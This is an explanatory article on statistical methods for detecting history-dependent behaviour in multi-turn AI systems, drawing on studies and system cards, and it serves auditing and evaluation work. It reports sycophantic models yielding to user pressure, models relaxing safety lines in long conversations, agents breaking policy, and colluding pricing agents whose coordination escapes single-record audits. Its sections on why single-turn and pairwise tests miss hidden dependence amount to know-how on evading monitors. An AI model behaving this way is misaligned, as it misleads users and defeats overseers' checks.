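# Detecting history-dependent behaviour in multi-turn AI systems

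## What it means for an AI system to depend on its history

A conversational AI system is history-dependent when its reply to a message can change with the earlier conversation. For example, an assistant might answer a factual question correctly in a fresh chat but answer the same question wrongly after ten turns of agreeing with everything the user claimed. The underlying model is the same in both cases, and only the earlier conversation differs. A tester who asks each question once, in a fresh chat, would not see the wrong answer.

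Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured history dependence in seven fairly small language models from 2023 and 2024. A scripted user insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, more and more forcefully over several turns, then asked the model to ignore all that and answer from the facts. After this reset, the models still ranked the user's wrong answer first on 41.2% of the questions and gave it an average probability of 0.40, compared with 0.10 in a clean conversation. In five cases with large effects, Shnaidman kept the reset message but deleted the turns of pressure, and the excess probability fell from 0.46 to almost exactly zero. The deleted turns contained the model's own answers as well as the user's claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models were yielding to the user or staying consistent with their own earlier answers.

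### Turns, histories and reply distributions

A turn is one message to the system together with its reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, counts turns the same way. But the "ten-turn" conversations in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) contain five messages and five replies, so they have five turns by this definition. The history of a message is everything before it that could affect the reply, including earlier messages, the system's earlier replies and any memory the system has stored from other sessions.

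Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a history changes the probabilities of the possible replies. K(r | m, h) denotes the probability that the system gives reply r to message m after history h. For a fixed message and history, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible replies and form the reply distribution. At the third turn of a chat, h consists of m₁, r₁, m₂ and r₂, plus any stored memory the system has loaded.

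A system is memoryless if the probability that it gives reply r to message m is the same after any history: K(r | m, h) = K(r | m, h′) for all r, m, h and h′. Systems that do depend on their history differ in how far back that dependence reaches.

| Kind of system | What the reply distribution depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | The current message alone | A translation service that treats each sentence as a new job |
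| First-order memory | The current message and the turn just before it | A shop's chatbot that reads "and in blue?" in the light of the last question and answer, and keeps nothing older |
| Order-k memory | The current message and at most the k preceding turns | An application that sends a model only the last k turns |
| Hidden state | The current message and an internal record, which the system updates as it goes and does not show | A support bot that sets a flag when a customer threatens to leave, and from then on quotes that customer lower prices when asked |

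The order of a memory measures only how far back earlier turns directly affect the next output. An automatic grader that tends to repeat its last verdict has first-order memory, because once the last verdict is known, older ones don't help predict the next. An early "no" can still affect many later verdicts, since each "no" makes the next one more likely. The support bot's flag has only two values, but no finite order k describes the bot, because the threat may be any number of turns back with nothing in later turns to reveal it.

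Books on probability use "memoryless" in another sense. Rivas, Huelga and Plenio (2014), in *Quantum Non-Markovianity*, define a Markov process as one in which the probability of the next value depends only on the latest value, and informally describe it as having no memory of its past values. Pleasance (2026), in *Lecture notes on classical and quantum non-Markovianity*, likewise calls a system "memoryless" if its state depends only on its immediate past. Both are describing first-order memory. An assistant that becomes more likely to agree because it has just agreed could therefore count as memoryless in a physics text, even though an auditor would want to detect that behaviour.

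### How history reaches a model with fixed weights

An ordinary language model does not learn during a conversation, because its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. It computes the probabilities of possible replies from the whole text of its input and carries no other memory from one reply to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each text generation request is "independent and stateless".

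The software around a model supplies its history. To continue a conversation, a developer either resends the earlier exchange along with the new message, or passes the identifier of the previous response and lets OpenAI's servers supply the rest. A stored conversation object can carry messages and tool outputs across sessions and devices. Some models can also receive their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's interface returns that reasoning encrypted by default, so it is effectively a hidden state to an outside tester.

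Let F be the model and A the rule the software uses to assemble the input. Then K(r | m, h) = F(r | A(m, h)). F never changes, so the kind of memory depends on what A includes in the input. The same model can be part of a memoryless system (A includes only the current message), an order-k system (A adds the last k turns) or a system with a hidden state (A adds a running summary that the user cannot read). A test result therefore applies to the whole system, and may not carry over to another product that uses the same model.

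Stored memory extends the history beyond the current chat. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. A background process condenses many past chats into a summary of what may be relevant. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new version of this process, shows two answers to the same question about what to buy for automatic flash in "my underwater photography setup". ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger.

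A new ChatGPT chat does not necessarily start with an empty history. Even a temporary chat can draw on existing memories unless the user selects the unpersonalised option at the start. The sources displayed under an answer may also leave out factors that shaped it, so the effects of stored memory are difficult to test.

Agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, also keep notes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window (the text that the model can take in at once). It then loads the user's standing instructions and the notes that Claude wrote based on the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a similar arrangement for developers, in which Claude writes files to a directory that outlasts the session and reads them back when a later task needs them.

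The system's own replies become input to every later turn, but they are the easiest part of the history to overlook because they look like output. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) deleted a model's earlier replies from conversations about videos, kept the user's messages and had the model answer the final question again. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.4 percentage points in one and 12.1 in another. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that previous responses also influence agents, which imitate them as if they were worked examples. From identical states, the imitation is stronger when the context is longer.

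### Changes with other causes

Some differences between early and late replies come from chance rather than history, since the same question in two fresh chats can get two different answers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used 12 models to judge program code, forum comments and meals, and gave them each item ten times under each condition. In a pilot without any history, agreement with the majority verdict was 95.9%, so occasional stray verdicts were normal. After 5 to 50 turns of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts, the share of "no" moved by about five percentage points on average, which is too small a shift to detect from a single pair of answers.

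A system may also change on a fixed schedule. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT nudges people to take a break during very long sessions. If the nudge depends only on session length, it comes regardless of what the user and the assistant have said. Probability theory distinguishes this from memory. Pleasance calls a process time-homogeneous when its transition rule depends on the time between two moments and not on when they occur, and a process without memory can still fail this condition.

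The turn number is itself a fact about the history, so isolating the effect of content requires comparing histories of equal length and different content. Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral conversations, which changed the probability of the wrong answer by only −0.007 and so ruled out length as the explanation. A provider can also create a false appearance of memory by replacing the model behind a product name halfway through a test. Temkit recorded version identifiers, where providers supplied them, so that later runs could check for this.

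Even a memoryless system may give worse replies later in a conversation if the user moves from harmless questions to dangerous ones. Part of *EUDAIMONIA* examines real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply breaks no requirement but a later one does. Selecting conversations this way locates the failures but doesn't show whether the earlier turns or the later message caused them.

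The same doubt applies to a result from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested eight models from 2026 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Of the failures that their automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. But each conversation has five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first even if they were spread evenly. The simulated user also follows a plan that can bring in new arguments or pressure at each turn, so a system with no memory could produce the other 14 percentage points by giving way when pushed harder.

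If the message stays the same while the context before it changes, the message cannot explain a difference in the model's responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way, placing different fixed contexts before each of 3,298 prepared messages that invite the model to agree with something. A matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly.

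### Wanted and unwanted dependence

Users expect much history-dependent behaviour, such as remembering a name or using the previous turn to interpret "make it shorter". In safety work, history dependence can be the fault or the remedy. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long time. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that makes the system answer an ordinary-looking request more cautiously after earlier signs of distress. Both behaviours depend on the system retaining earlier messages. In OpenAI's internal tests of the new training on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the intended safe replies improved by 50%.

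An audit must distinguish justified changes of answer from defects. Pulipaka and colleagues separate two rules: a model should not abandon a supported position because the user insists or is upset, and it should revise that position when the user brings new evidence. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the models broke the first rule in an average of 33% of the sycophancy conversations and never broke the second. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a related distinction by counting agreement as a failure only if the model should have corrected or resisted the user's claim.

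An auditor needs to specify a property of the reply that matters, such as its accuracy, whether it is a refusal, or a price it quotes. The auditor also needs to specify a class of differences in history that should not affect that property, such as flattery, insistence without reasons, or unrelated small talk. The auditor then tests whether the property changes when the history differs in these ways.

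### Statistics, tests and experiments

Suppose an auditor marks each reply in a set of conversations A if it agrees with the user and D if it disagrees. A marginal statistic uses single turns, such as the share of replies marked A. A pairwise statistic uses two turns at a time, such as how often A follows A or how often the third reply matches the first. The joint distribution gives the probability of every complete sequence, of which there are 1,024 for ten replies. An auditor who has the joint distribution can calculate the marginal and pairwise statistics by adding up probabilities, but generally can't recover the joint distribution from those statistics.

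A property of a system is identifiable from certain statistics if no two systems that differ in the property produce the same statistics. When a property is not identifiable, more data of the same kind does not help, because further conversations only make the estimates of those statistics more precise.

When an effect is identifiable, how well a test detects it depends on the amount of data. A test's size is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none, and its power is the probability that it reports an effect when there is one. Temkit's study illustrates the trade-off between the two. It had 8,387 scores, but scores for the same item resemble one another, so Temkit estimates that they carry about as much information as 870 independent scores. With that much data and a size of 0.05/22, to allow for 22 comparisons, the test has 80% power to detect a shift of about a tenth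 of a standard deviation.

Total variation distance is one measure of how far apart two reply distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each reply. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a judge says "no" with probability 0.50 after one history and 0.55 after another, and otherwise says "yes", the distance is 0.05.

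Finally, an auditor can observe a system or intervene on it. In recorded conversations, users choose their messages in response to earlier replies, so certain messages tend to follow certain histories, and many combinations never occur. An auditor who intervenes chooses both the message and the history. In a replay test, the auditor sends the same current message after different histories and compares the replies, as Temkit and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. The auditor can also create off-path histories, which do not arise in ordinary use, such as the conversations in *The Cost of Conversation* with all the assistant's replies removed. The system has a reply distribution after such a history too, but logs of ordinary use contain no samples from it.

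## What single-turn tests and average rates can show

An auditor can collect two kinds of evidence without reading whole conversations. In a fresh-session test, the auditor opens a new chat, sends one message and grades the reply. With logged data, the auditor grades many replies from ordinary use, regardless of what came before them, and averages the results. Both methods produce a single "failure rate", so they are easy to confuse, but the first estimates how often the system fails with no conversation history, and the second estimates how often it fails on average across the histories that occur in ordinary use. A system can score well on either test and still depend heavily on its history.

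### Fresh sessions

A fresh-session test samples replies from K(r | m, ∅), where ∅ is the empty history. Suppose an assistant gives an unsafe reply to a certain message 0.1% of the time at turn one, but 20% of the time at turn ten, after nine turns of a particular kind. An auditor who runs 1,000 fresh sessions expects one failure and has a 37% chance of finding none. These sessions give a valid estimate of the first-turn rate. Running 100,000 would make that estimate more precise but would still provide no information about the rate at turn ten.

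If the system fails at the tenth turn 20% of the time, twenty ten-turn conversations would have a 99% chance of producing at least one such failure (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99) and need only 200 replies. This assumes the auditor already knows which nine turns to send first, and finding them is usually the hard part.

The auditor's account must also have no stored memories that the product loads into new chats, or the result may not apply to a new user.

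### Average rates over logged turns

An average over logged turns combines turns with many different histories. If w(m, h) is the share of logged turns with message m and history h, and K(failure | m, h) is the probability of failure given that message and history, the average failure rate is the sum of w(m, h) × K(failure | m, h) over all messages and histories. The average therefore depends on the users, who largely determine w, as well as on the system, which determines K.

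Suppose that 2% of logged turns are dangerous tenth turns, which fail 20% of the time, and that the other turns fail 0.1% of the time. The average failure rate is then about 0.5%, the same as for a memoryless assistant that fails 0.5% of the time on every turn. If users start having longer chats and the share of dangerous tenth turns doubles to 4%, the average rises to about 0.9%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

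The auditor could compare the 0.5% from the logs with the 0.1% from fresh sessions. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it may only mean that users send harder messages later in a conversation.

Some history dependence leaves the average rate unchanged at every turn. Suppose two assistants either agree or disagree with the user in each reply. The first tosses a fair coin every time. The second tosses a fair coin for its first reply and then repeats its previous answer 80% of the time. At any later turn, the second assistant agrees with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both assistants therefore agree half the time at every turn, so breaking the average down by turn number doesn't distinguish them. The difference appears in whole conversations, where the first assistant gives ten identical answers in 0.2% of ten-turn conversations and the second does so in 13%.

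If the auditor picks one random turn from each conversation, the two assistants produce data with the same distribution, so the auditor can't tell them apart. If the auditor keeps all ten replies and calculates the share of agreement in each conversation, the mean is still 50% for both, but the standard deviation is 16 percentage points for the coin-tosser and 29 for the repeater. This difference distinguishes the assistants, but the standard deviation is not a marginal statistic, because it depends on how replies in the same conversation vary together. An auditor who treats all the replies as independent will also overstate the precision of the repeater's average.

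### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The same short argument explains both problems. Let X be all the data that a test uses. Let P₀ be the distribution of X for a memoryless system and P₁ its distribution for a history-dependent one. Let φ(x) be the probability that the test raises an alarm when the data are x. For most tests φ(x) is always 0 or 1, but the argument also covers tests with a random element. Then:

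- size = Σ P₀(x) φ(x)
- power = Σ P₁(x) φ(x)

If P₀ and P₁ are equal, the two sums are equal term by term, so power equals size. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then flags the history-dependent system exactly 5% of the time. Sample size makes no difference, because if single observations have the same distribution under both systems, so do a million independent observations. A more sophisticated statistic or a trained classifier does not help either, because the proof holds for any φ.

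For any history-dependent system, one can define a memoryless system that always replies as the first does in a fresh session. The two give identical results in fresh sessions, so no fresh-session test can detect history dependence of any kind or strength.

When P₀ and P₁ differ, the total variation distance between them, TV, limits what a test can achieve. The difference between power and size is Σ (P₁(x) − P₀(x)) φ(x). This sum is largest when φ(x) is 1 wherever P₁(x) exceeds P₀(x) and 0 elsewhere, and its value is then exactly TV. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, the share of history-dependent systems that the test flags and the share of memoryless systems that it clears. So:

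balanced accuracy = (power + 1 − size) / 2 ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

When the distance is 0, no test can do better than a coin toss, or 50% balanced accuracy, however much data it uses. For the judge whose chance of saying "no" is 0.50 after one history and 0.55 after another, a test using a single verdict can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 52.5%. With 1,000 independent verdicts, all given after the same history, that maximum rises to about 94%.

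The distance between the two assistants is 0 if the auditor collects only single turns from separate conversations, however many there are. For one complete ten-turn conversation, the distance is 0.66, which allows a balanced accuracy of 83%. The test that achieves this accuracy raises an alarm when at least six of the last nine replies each repeat the one before it.

### Price audits and coordination between bidders

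*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the equal-distribution argument to audits of pricing algorithms. These audits typically test whether one firm's prices or bids are out of line with normal competition. Xu and colleagues studied auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They split each bid into a part that public information explains and an unexplained remainder.

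In their scheme, the colluding bidders share a secret key. In each round, they combine it with public data to compute the same random-looking number, which they use to set their remainders. Each bidder's remainders have the same distribution as under competition, but the colluders' remainders rise and fall together. The seller loses money because it receives only the highest bid. For example, if two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are always equal.

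One bidder's complete record has the same distribution whether or not the bidder is colluding, so the power of any test on that record equals its size. In simulations, a test combining six statistics from one bidder's record raised an alarm in only 2% of trials, even with perfect coordination and 20,000 rounds. The test's nominal size was 5%, but the correction for using several statistics makes its true size smaller. A test that compared two bidders on the same data reached a power of 1.

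The hidden dependence in this scheme is between bidders, not across time. The shared number is new in each round, so a bidder's earlier remainders don't help predict its next one. The result therefore doesn't show that memory can go undetected in a long record of one system's behaviour. Xu and colleagues also simulated a shared signal that carries over from one round to the next. With a persistence of 0.5, the correlation between one bidder's successive remainders was 0.40, which an auditor could detect from that bidder's remainders alone. With a persistence of 0.9, even a test of the overall distribution of one bidder's remainders flagged them. Examining one bidder at a time corresponds to examining one turn at a time in an audit of conversations.

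Having the right data does not guarantee detection. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of bids from an auction market on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and found that bids from pairs of honest bidders were strongly correlated. To keep false alarms at 5%, a screen for coordination would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. A longer record would not lower this threshold. They estimate that five bidders coordinating at the threshold would take between 4.6% and 10.6% of the seller's revenue. Auditors of conversational systems face a similar difficulty, because a test for harmful dependence on history has to allow for the many harmless ways in which ordinary assistants depend on it.

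Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid under three different prompts each. The models showed far less coordination than the simulations did. The remainders had a correlation of 0.053 for two agents running the same model and 0.0001 for agents running different models.

### Judging an action without its history

Sometimes an auditor needs the history even to tell whether a reply is a failure. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of workplace tasks for AI agents. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but the action breaks company policy in only one of them. In one pair, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product, and the update has the required approval in only one of the two tasks.

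One automated judge received only the final action and the policy. A second judge also received the earlier steps and relevant records, and worked out facts such as who had approved what. The first judge flagged 9% of the violations (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), and the second flagged 96% (90% to 98%). When Cong and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other language models as the judge, the first judge's rate ranged from 7% to 13% and the second's from 88% to 97%.

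The judge without the history receives the same action for both tasks in a pair, so it should flag compliant tasks about as often as violations, giving a balanced accuracy of about 50% whichever model does the judging. The judge with the history cleared 94% of the compliant tasks, for a balanced accuracy of 95%.

Access to the history alone was not enough. A rule-based guard that read the earlier steps but did not work out what they implied for the policy still missed 92% of the violations. GuardAgent, which reasons about the agent's whole sequence of steps, missed 39%.

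Cong and colleagues wrote the violations to look harmless in isolation, so the 9% figure does not estimate how often single-action checks fail in practice. When they applied both kinds of judging to four weeks of records from a real marketing agent, reading the history raised the detection rate by 49 percentage points, compared with 87 in the written cases. The judges are also language models and may share blind spots with other models, although the main judge agreed closely with human labels.

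*LatentRiskBench* holds the agent's action fixed and varies the information given to a judge, so it doesn't test for history dependence as defined here, which is whether the agent would act differently after a different history. An agent that publishes whenever a user asks, without checking for approval, is memoryless in this respect and breaks the policy for that reason. Grading even a memoryless system can therefore require the full conversation.

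### Separate scores for single turns and conversations

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. In late 2026, the largest developers report single-turn and multi-turn results separately. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports both kinds of result for the model with and without the standing instructions used on claude.ai.

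| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Single-turn: harmless replies | Multi-turn: conversations appropriate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no standing instructions | 99.30% | 60% |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% |
| Child safety, no standing instructions | 99.90% | 84% |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |

The drop from 99.30% to 60% cannot establish history dependence, because the two tests use different messages and different grading criteria. In the multi-turn test, another Claude model plays a user according to an expert's description, and one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation. A memoryless system that replies appropriately 95% of the time would complete only 60% of ten-turn conversations without a failure (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99.30% per reply, it would complete 93% of them. Unless the conversations were very long, the number of replies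 alone cannot explain the drop, but harder messages or stricter grading could explain it without any memory.

Anthropic's expert reviewers provide more direct evidence. They observed that in extended conversations the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". A history-dependence test should look for this kind of behaviour, although a change in the user's wording could also produce it.

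Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity with Claude Opus 5 and added one on influence operations for Fable 5.1. The influence operations test has 16 scenarios, each with ten conversations in which simulated users gradually reveal a deceptive purpose. For disordered eating, Anthropic publishes only single-turn scores; experts review the longer conversations but do not score them.

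OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar division, with separate results for fixed sets of hostile prompts and for attackers that adapt over several turns. It also covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which, typically, no single message reveals the user's harmful intent. Another set of tests represents difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates therefore do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps a separate section for multi-turn attacks and has another for mental-health tests with simulated users.

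Salmani and Lewis (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that models that are safe on the first turn do not reliably stay safe when a hostile user keeps pushing. They also point out that the EU's AI Act and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI make evaluation part of assessing systemic risks, but do not explicitly address the limits of single-turn testing.

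A score for whole conversations can show that an intervention works without showing what role history plays. Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The study simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs, each of whom had three 12-turn conversations with an assistant. In one conversation the assistant received periodic prompts to ground its replies, in another a single prompt to adopt a safety-minded persona, and in the third neither. Two language models that did not see these prompts scored how far the assistant had endorsed the beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

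The periodic prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value was 0.0078, close to the minimum of 0.0039 this type of test can give with nine users. Liu and colleagues detected no difference between the periodic prompts and the single one.

The study is small, and both the users and the judges were artificial. Even with the prompts hidden, a classifier could identify the condition from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The study has no fresh-session condition, so it doesn't show how much a single-turn test would have missed. It also doesn't show at which turn the assistant began to endorse the beliefs, because each score covers a whole conversation.

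### When single-turn tests are enough

If an auditor knows that a system is memoryless, testing it in fresh sessions is enough, because the results apply at any point in any conversation. A failure rate of 0.1% per reply, for example, implies about a 1% chance of at least one failure in ten turns. Fresh-session tests cannot show that the system is memoryless, so the auditor has to establish that another way. For a translation service, the auditor could inspect the software to confirm that it sends the model only the current sentence and stores nothing that could affect later translations. The auditor would need to check again after any update that might add earlier sentences to the input.

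Single-turn tests are also much cheaper. A ten-turn conversation requires ten replies, and if the software resends the whole conversation each time, the model has to process about 55 turns of text (1 + 2 + … + 10). Evaluators can therefore run larger samples of single-turn tests and get more precise results. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm, without standing instructions, the margin of error was 0.34 percentage points for single turns and 14 for conversations. Grading an existing record with its history costs far less than generating new conversations. The history-aware judge in *LatentRiskBench* typically added 0.43 seconds and about $0.003 per action.

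A single-turn test is easy to repeat. An auditor can send the same message to two versions of a system and attribute any reliable difference in the replies to the change in version. When a simulated user responds to each reply, the two versions start receiving different messages as soon as their replies differ.

A high failure rate in fresh sessions is a valid finding even for a history-dependent system. Every conversation has a first turn, so if the test messages represent how users begin, the first-turn failure rate is a lower bound on the share of conversations that contain a failure. A low first-turn rate does not give an upper bound, because most failures may occur in later turns.

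## What statistics on pairs of turns can show

An auditor who has whole conversations can compare the replies two at a time. The coin-tosser and the repeater from the previous section agree with the user equally often, but agreement follows agreement 80% of the time for the repeater and 50% for the coin-tosser. Four ten-turn conversations contain 36 pairs of adjacent replies, and 30 pairs are enough to tell the two apart. A test that flags an assistant for 20 or more repeats in 30 pairs will flag the coin-tosser 4.9% of the time (the test's size) and the repeater 97% of the time (its power).

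Statistics on pairs of turns can also show that memory extends further back than the preceding turn, but they cannot rule this out, because some strong forms of memory do not affect them.

### Dependence between two replies

Suppose the auditor fixes every message in advance and the system is memoryless. Its replies are then independent, so the probability that it agrees at both turn 4 and turn 5 is the product of the two separate probabilities. If the measured probability of agreeing at both turns reliably differs from this product, the system has memory.

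Recorded conversations need more care, because users tend to stay on one subject. A memoryless system that refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about cooking will produce long runs of refusals and long runs of answers. Its replies depend on one another only because the questions do. To rule out this explanation, the auditor can put the messages in random order or compare replies to the same message.

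### The Chapman–Kolmogorov check

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the replies at three successive turns, with the messages fixed. For any system at all, the probability of the third reply given the first is an average over the possible second replies:

P(x₃ | x₁) = Σ P(x₃ | x₂, x₁) P(x₂ | x₁)

If the system has first-order memory, x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known, so P(x₃ | x₂, x₁) equals P(x₃ | x₂). The formula becomes

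P(x₃ | x₁) = Σ P(x₃ | x₂) P(x₂ | x₁)

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. Every term in it is a pairwise statistic, so an auditor can estimate both sides and compare them.

The assistant that repeats itself 80% of the time gives a third reply that matches its first if it repeats itself twice or switches twice. With first-order memory, this happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of sessions. If the auditor reliably finds 75% instead, the replies do not have first-order memory. If the auditor already knows the 80% figure, a test at the 5% significance level needs about 260 independent sessions to detect this difference with 80% power.

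A hidden state could produce the 75%. Suppose the system picks a mode at the start of each session and keeps it. In 7 sessions out of 15 it always repeats its previous reply, and in the other 8 it does so 62.5% of the time. Adjacent replies then match 80% of the time, and replies two turns apart match 75% of the time.

A failed check rules out first-order memory only for the labels that the auditor compared. For example, an assistant might end every reply with a running tally of how often it has agreed, and read only that reply when writing the next. This assistant has first-order memory, but the tally carries information from the whole conversation. If the auditor keeps only the labels A and D, the tally is lost and the labels can fail the check.

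The repetition rate may also change during a session. The equation still holds for a first-order system, but the auditor has to use separate rates for the step from turn 1 to turn 2 and the step from turn 2 to turn 3. Using a single average rate for both can cause a false alarm.

### Why passing the check does not prove first-order memory

The two formulas above differ only in whether x₁ appears beside x₂. They can give the same total even when x₁ matters, because its effects after different second replies can cancel out. Physicists who study memory in random processes know this problem. Gangwar and Sen (2026) conclude in *Genuine and Non-Genuine Quantum Non-Markovianity* that memory is "in general a multi-time property".

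The probabilist Joseph Doob once made the same point to William Feller, who did not believe it at first but then constructed an example that proved Doob right. Canturk and Breuer (2024), in *On positively divisible non-Markovian processes*, retell the story, credit Paul Lévy with the same observation, and work through Feller's example.

Feller's example has three possible values, which could stand for replies that agree, disagree or ask a question. The third reply is the same kind as the first two if they match, and the remaining kind if they differ. The nine possible sequences each have probability 1/9. All nine combinations of any two replies are equally likely, so any two replies are independent. Both sides of the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation therefore equal 1/3 for every choice of x₁ and x₃, and the system passes the check even though the first two replies determine the third.

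### Three replies with independent pairs

A simpler example uses only two kinds of reply, agreeing with the user (A) and disagreeing (D). In each three-turn session, the assistant chooses each of its first two replies by tossing a fair coin. Its third reply is A if exactly one of the first two was A, and D otherwise. This rule is exclusive-or, written x₃ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, where xᵢ is 1 if reply i is A and 0 if it is D.

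| First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | D | 1/4 |
| D | A | A | 1/4 |
| A | D | A | 1/4 |
| A | A | D | 1/4 |

Any two of the three reply columns contain DD, DA, AD and AA exactly once each, so each pair of replies has the same distribution as two fair coin tosses. By the equal-distribution argument, a test that uses only one pair of turns per session has power equal to its size, however many sessions it uses. An auditor could find the rule by tallying all three pairs from the same sessions and comparing the tallies, but together those tallies contain information about all three turns.

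The rule is easy to see when all three replies are examined together, because every session contains either no agreements or two. A memoryless coin-tosser would produce such a session half the time, and eight in a row with probability 1/256, or 0.4%. Five sessions are enough for a test that always detects the rule and has a false-positive rate of 3.1%.

Real behaviour would be less regular, so suppose the third reply follows the rule only 90% of the time. An auditor who runs eight sessions and raises an alarm when at least seven fit the rule has a false-alarm rate of 3.5% and a power of 81%. With 13 sessions and a threshold of ten, the false-alarm rate is 4.6% and the power is 97%. If the reply followed the rule only 55% of the time, the auditor would need about 620 sessions for 80% power.

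These figures apply only if the auditor knows which three turns to examine. A ten-turn session contains 120 sets of three. The auditor would need 27 sessions to search all of them for the rule or its opposite with 87% power against the 90% version, while keeping the overall false-positive rate below 5%. The search remains feasible here because the rule is strong and involves only three turns.

Replies do not have to be yes-or-no for such a test to work. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, compare the joint distribution of three variables with what their pairs and single distributions would give:

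P(x, y, z) − P(x, y)P(z) − P(y, z)P(x) − P(x, z)P(y) + 2P(x)P(y)P(z)

This quantity is zero everywhere if at least one of the variables is independent of the other two together. In the exclusive-or example, it is +1/8 for the four sequences that occur and −1/8 for the four that don't. The test can handle any data with a suitable numerical measure of similarity, which could include the full text of replies.

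A statistic computed on three variables together can still miss the pattern that links them. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, built two distributions of three variables. One contains only rules that link two variables at a time, and the other contains an exclusive-or rule. All the standard measures of shared information have the same values for both distributions. These measures include transfer entropy, which researchers use to estimate how far one sequence influences another. James and Crutchfield also ran ten programs that infer networks of dependence from data. With default settings, all ten found no connections among the variables in either distribution.

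### Rules that run through a whole conversation

The exclusive-or example concerns separate sessions of three turns. A system could also apply the rule continuously, so that each reply depends on the two before it:

X(t) = X(t−1) ⊕ X(t−2) ⊕ N(t)

Here N(t) is random noise that reverses the reply 10% of the time, and the first two replies are fair coin tosses. Any two replies that are one or two turns apart (lag 1 or 2) are independent, so an auditor who checked only those lags would conclude that the system is memoryless.

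Replies three turns apart are not independent. The rule for the previous turn is X(t−1) = X(t−2) ⊕ X(t−3) ⊕ N(t−1). Substituting it into the formula makes X(t−2) appear twice, and anything combined with itself by exclusive-or cancels. What remains is

X(t) = X(t−3) ⊕ N(t) ⊕ N(t−1)

The two replies match when both noise terms cause a reversal or neither does, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Replies chosen by coin toss would match 50% of the time. An auditor can therefore detect this system from pairs of turns, provided they check lag three.

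Checking more lags does not solve the problem in general. One example is X(t) = X(t−3) ⊕ X(t−5) ⊕ N(t), with the same noise and fair coin tosses for the first five replies. The same kind of substitution shows that pairs are independent at every lag below 31. At lag 31, sixteen noise terms have accumulated, so the replies match only 51.4% of the time. A ten-turn conversation has no replies that far apart, so all its pairs are independent, even though each reply after the fifth equals X(t−3) ⊕ X(t−5) 90% of the time. Comparing those three replies together would therefore reveal the dependence.

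Tests on larger groups of turns can fail in the same way. Suppose a session has k + 1 turns, and the system chooses each of the first k replies, A or B, by a fair coin toss. The last reply is A if an odd number of the earlier ones were A, and B otherwise. Any k of the replies are then independent, so a test on k turns at a time cannot detect the rule. If the auditor knows the rule, a test on all k + 1 turns needs no more sessions than before, but searching for an unknown rule takes far more data as k grows.

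### Studies of adjacent turns in language models

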